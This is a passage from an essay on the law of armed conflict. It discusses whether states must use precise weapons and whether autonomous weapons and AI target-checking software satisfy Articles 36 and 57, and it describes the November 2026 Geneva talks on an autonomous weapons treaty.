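Quéguiner thinks people exaggerate the risk that states would avoid owning precise weapons to escape a duty to use them, because the main benefits of precision are military. An air force that can destroy a bridge with one bomb instead of dozens won't give that up to avoid a legal duty. The incentive to avoid ownership is a more serious problem for equipment that protects civilians but does little to win battles, such as software that stops a missile from hitting a marked hospital. An army might well leave the software out if installing it meant having to keep it switched on. For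 equipment like this, a duty that applies only to owners isn't enough, and states would need to agree to install it.

### Sharing the technology

Gross asks whether states with drones should have to share them, since more humane weapons could then spare civilians in more wars. But sharing them also makes the recipient better at fighting. A state has some reason to supply guided bombs to an ally that is defending itself and would otherwise use unguided ones, but not to an aggressor.

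A general duty to share therefore seems wrong for weapons but more plausible for methods of avoiding civilian harm. An army could teach others how to estimate the damage a bomb will do, or how to keep an up-to-date list of hospitals and schools. This would do much less to help an aggressor win than sharing weapons would.

### When the weapon is jammed or scarce

An enemy may jam a drone's radio link, or an army may have too few crews to fly its drones. Gross asks whether the attacker must then call off the attack, which would make the enemy safe while the jamming lasted. The law requires only feasible precautions, which largely settles the question. If a drone can't fly, using it isn't feasible, and the commander may use another weapon as long as the civilian harm is proportionate. But if the attack can wait until the link is restored, waiting may itself be a feasible precaution.

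A shortage of discriminating weapons can justify using a cruder one today. Suppose an army has ten guided bombs and is about to attack ten targets in open country, where each guided bomb would save an average of 0.05 lives. Next month it may have to attack ten targets in a town, where each would save an average of 0.95. Using all ten bombs now would save 0.5 lives, while using them in the town would save 9.5. The army should therefore keep them if the chance of the battle in the town is at least about 5 per cent.

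Sassòli and Quintin accept this reasoning, but say that cost should not count once an army has both weapons. They would let it save guided bombs for especially important targets or for strikes where civilians are in particular danger. By this test, expense was a bad reason for the Israeli army's reported use of unguided bombs on junior militants in Gaza. A shortage of guided bombs would have been a better reason, but it would still have been hard to justify dropping unguided bombs on homes where families were living.

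### Reviewing new weapons

Article 36 of the Protocol also requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 report that fewer than 20 countries were known to carry out such reviews. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, but denies that customary law requires it to.

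Article 36 doesn't create a duty to develop better weapons. A reviewer has to decide whether a weapon would be lawful, not whether another design would kill fewer people. But reviews can make a duty to use discriminating weapons easier to follow. Buchan argues that commanders can learn from these reviews how to use AI lawfully.

Reviewing AI is difficult partly because developers can't always explain why a neural network behaves as it does. Reviewers also need technical experts, who may not be available to a commander in the field.

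### Whether a machine can take precautions

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but doesn't require human judgment about targets. In his view, a weapon would comply if it could carry out that analysis as well as a person could. He wants armies to aim for the "best application possible" of the law, even if a machine provides it.

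The US government takes a similar view. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it argued that such technology could have humanitarian benefits, for example by making commanders more aware of civilians and reducing the need to fire immediately in self-defence. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2019 that human control can be useful but should not be "an end in itself".

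The ICRC holds that the law requires combatants to make judgments about each particular context. Greece and Germany also believe the law requires some human control. Britain has said that direct human involvement in every detailed action may be neither practical nor desirable.

Jensen uses an example from the scholar Merel Ekelhof to show that control in war is already spread among many people. An F-16 pilot who can't see the target because of bad weather relies on a team that has already checked it, a computer that suggests when to release the bomb, and the bomb's guidance system. Jensen concludes that the people who "plan or decide" on an attack include commanders at every level, and that responsibility also extends to those who develop and approve the weapon.

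This helps answer the worry about responsibility, but it weakens Jensen's main claim. If people must do everything feasible to verify a target, they must judge whether the weapon can verify it where they are sending it. The team behind Ekelhof's pilot had also examined one particular target, whereas someone who launches an autonomous weapon may know only that it will look for a certain type of vehicle. Article 57 most plausibly requires human judgment about each launch, though not necessarily about each target the weapon then selects.

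Jensen also says that autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack in response to information from outside or from their own sensors. Nobody could have called off the drones that Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia, because they had no antennas. This matters more the longer a weapon searches without a communications link.

If Jensen and Gross are both right, the law could eventually require armies to use some autonomous weapons. If an army owned a machine that reliably took better precautions than its crews, it would have to use the machine where feasible. Jensen's argument alone doesn't imply this duty, because a weapon can be lawful without being the best one available.

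### Checking targets with software

The legal case for AI is stronger when the software checks targets than when it proposes them. Quéguiner holds that an attacker in doubt must look for more information, and that suspicion alone does not justify bombing. If time passes between planning an attack and carrying it out, the attacker must also update the information. The Americans who struck the school in Minab seem to have failed to do this.

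Suppose an army has software that compares old entries in its target database with recent satellite images, and the software would have flagged the wall between the school and the naval base. Running that check before a strike would be a feasible precaution, so Article 57 would seem to require it. Gross cites Frederik Rosén's similar suggestion that states may have to use drones to gather information when they are unsure whether an attack will kill civilians.

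Software that proposes targets can make verification worse. If an officer could spend half an hour on a target that isn't urgent but approves it after 20 seconds, the army isn't doing everything feasible to verify it. Having too many proposed targets is no excuse, since the army could attack fewer of them.

In 2026 Human Rights Watch and the campaign group Article 36 called for a halt to AI targeting. A halt is easy to defend for software that proposes targets faster than people can check them, because Article 57 already counts against such use. Extending the halt to software that only looks for schools and hospitals near a target would remove a safeguard.

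### The November 2026 conference in Geneva

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects can't be sufficiently predicted. It would limit what other autonomous weapons can target, how long they can operate and how large an area they can cover. It would also keep them away from civilians and require human supervision.

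States had a chance to start negotiating such rules in November 2026, when the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. Løvold reported beforehand that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had suggested completing a "draft protocol" by 2028 (*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In a statement the same week, the ICRC urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

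The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most want. Jurist reports that opposition from powers including the United States and Russia prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The US preferred voluntary norms, while Russia said existing law already covered the weapons. The conference instead told a group of government experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, leaving states to decide afterwards whether it will be binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes how little the states agreed on. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted it.

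For now, existing law remains the main legal limit on these weapons. Russia is right that Article 57 applies to them, but states disagree about how much human judgment it requires. A new treaty could settle that.

### Whether a ban and a duty can both hold

A ban on some weapons is compatible with a duty to use others. Armies may not use poison or lasers designed to blind, even if doing so would not endanger civilians. A commander therefore has to choose the least harmful of the lawful weapons available. If states adopted the ICRC's proposals, she might still have to use guided bombs, drones operated by crews, or software that blocks strikes on hospitals.

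The two conflict when the banned weapon would spare more civilians. In Nathan Wood's example of an attack on a command centre in a city, an autonomous drone would probably kill three or four fewer civilians than a guided bomb. Under the ICRC's ban, an army with only these two options would have to use the bomb or call off the attack.

A ban could still be justified if it saved more lives elsewhere. An exception for drones that recognise soldiers well enough would let each army judge its own drones, and armies with poor drones would probably claim the exception too. Outsiders can check whether a state has broken a total ban more easily than whether its software meets a standard of accuracy. States accepted a similar trade-off when they banned tear gas as a means of warfare, even though using it to clear a building might sometimes have caused fewer deaths.

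However, if autonomous drones came to recognise soldiers much more reliably than human crews do, a ban would lead to more deaths each time an army used a cruder weapon instead. States could reconsider the ban at the convention's review conferences, which take place about every five years. But the consensus rule that let a few states block a treaty mandate in 2026 would also let a few states stop the others from relaxing a ban.
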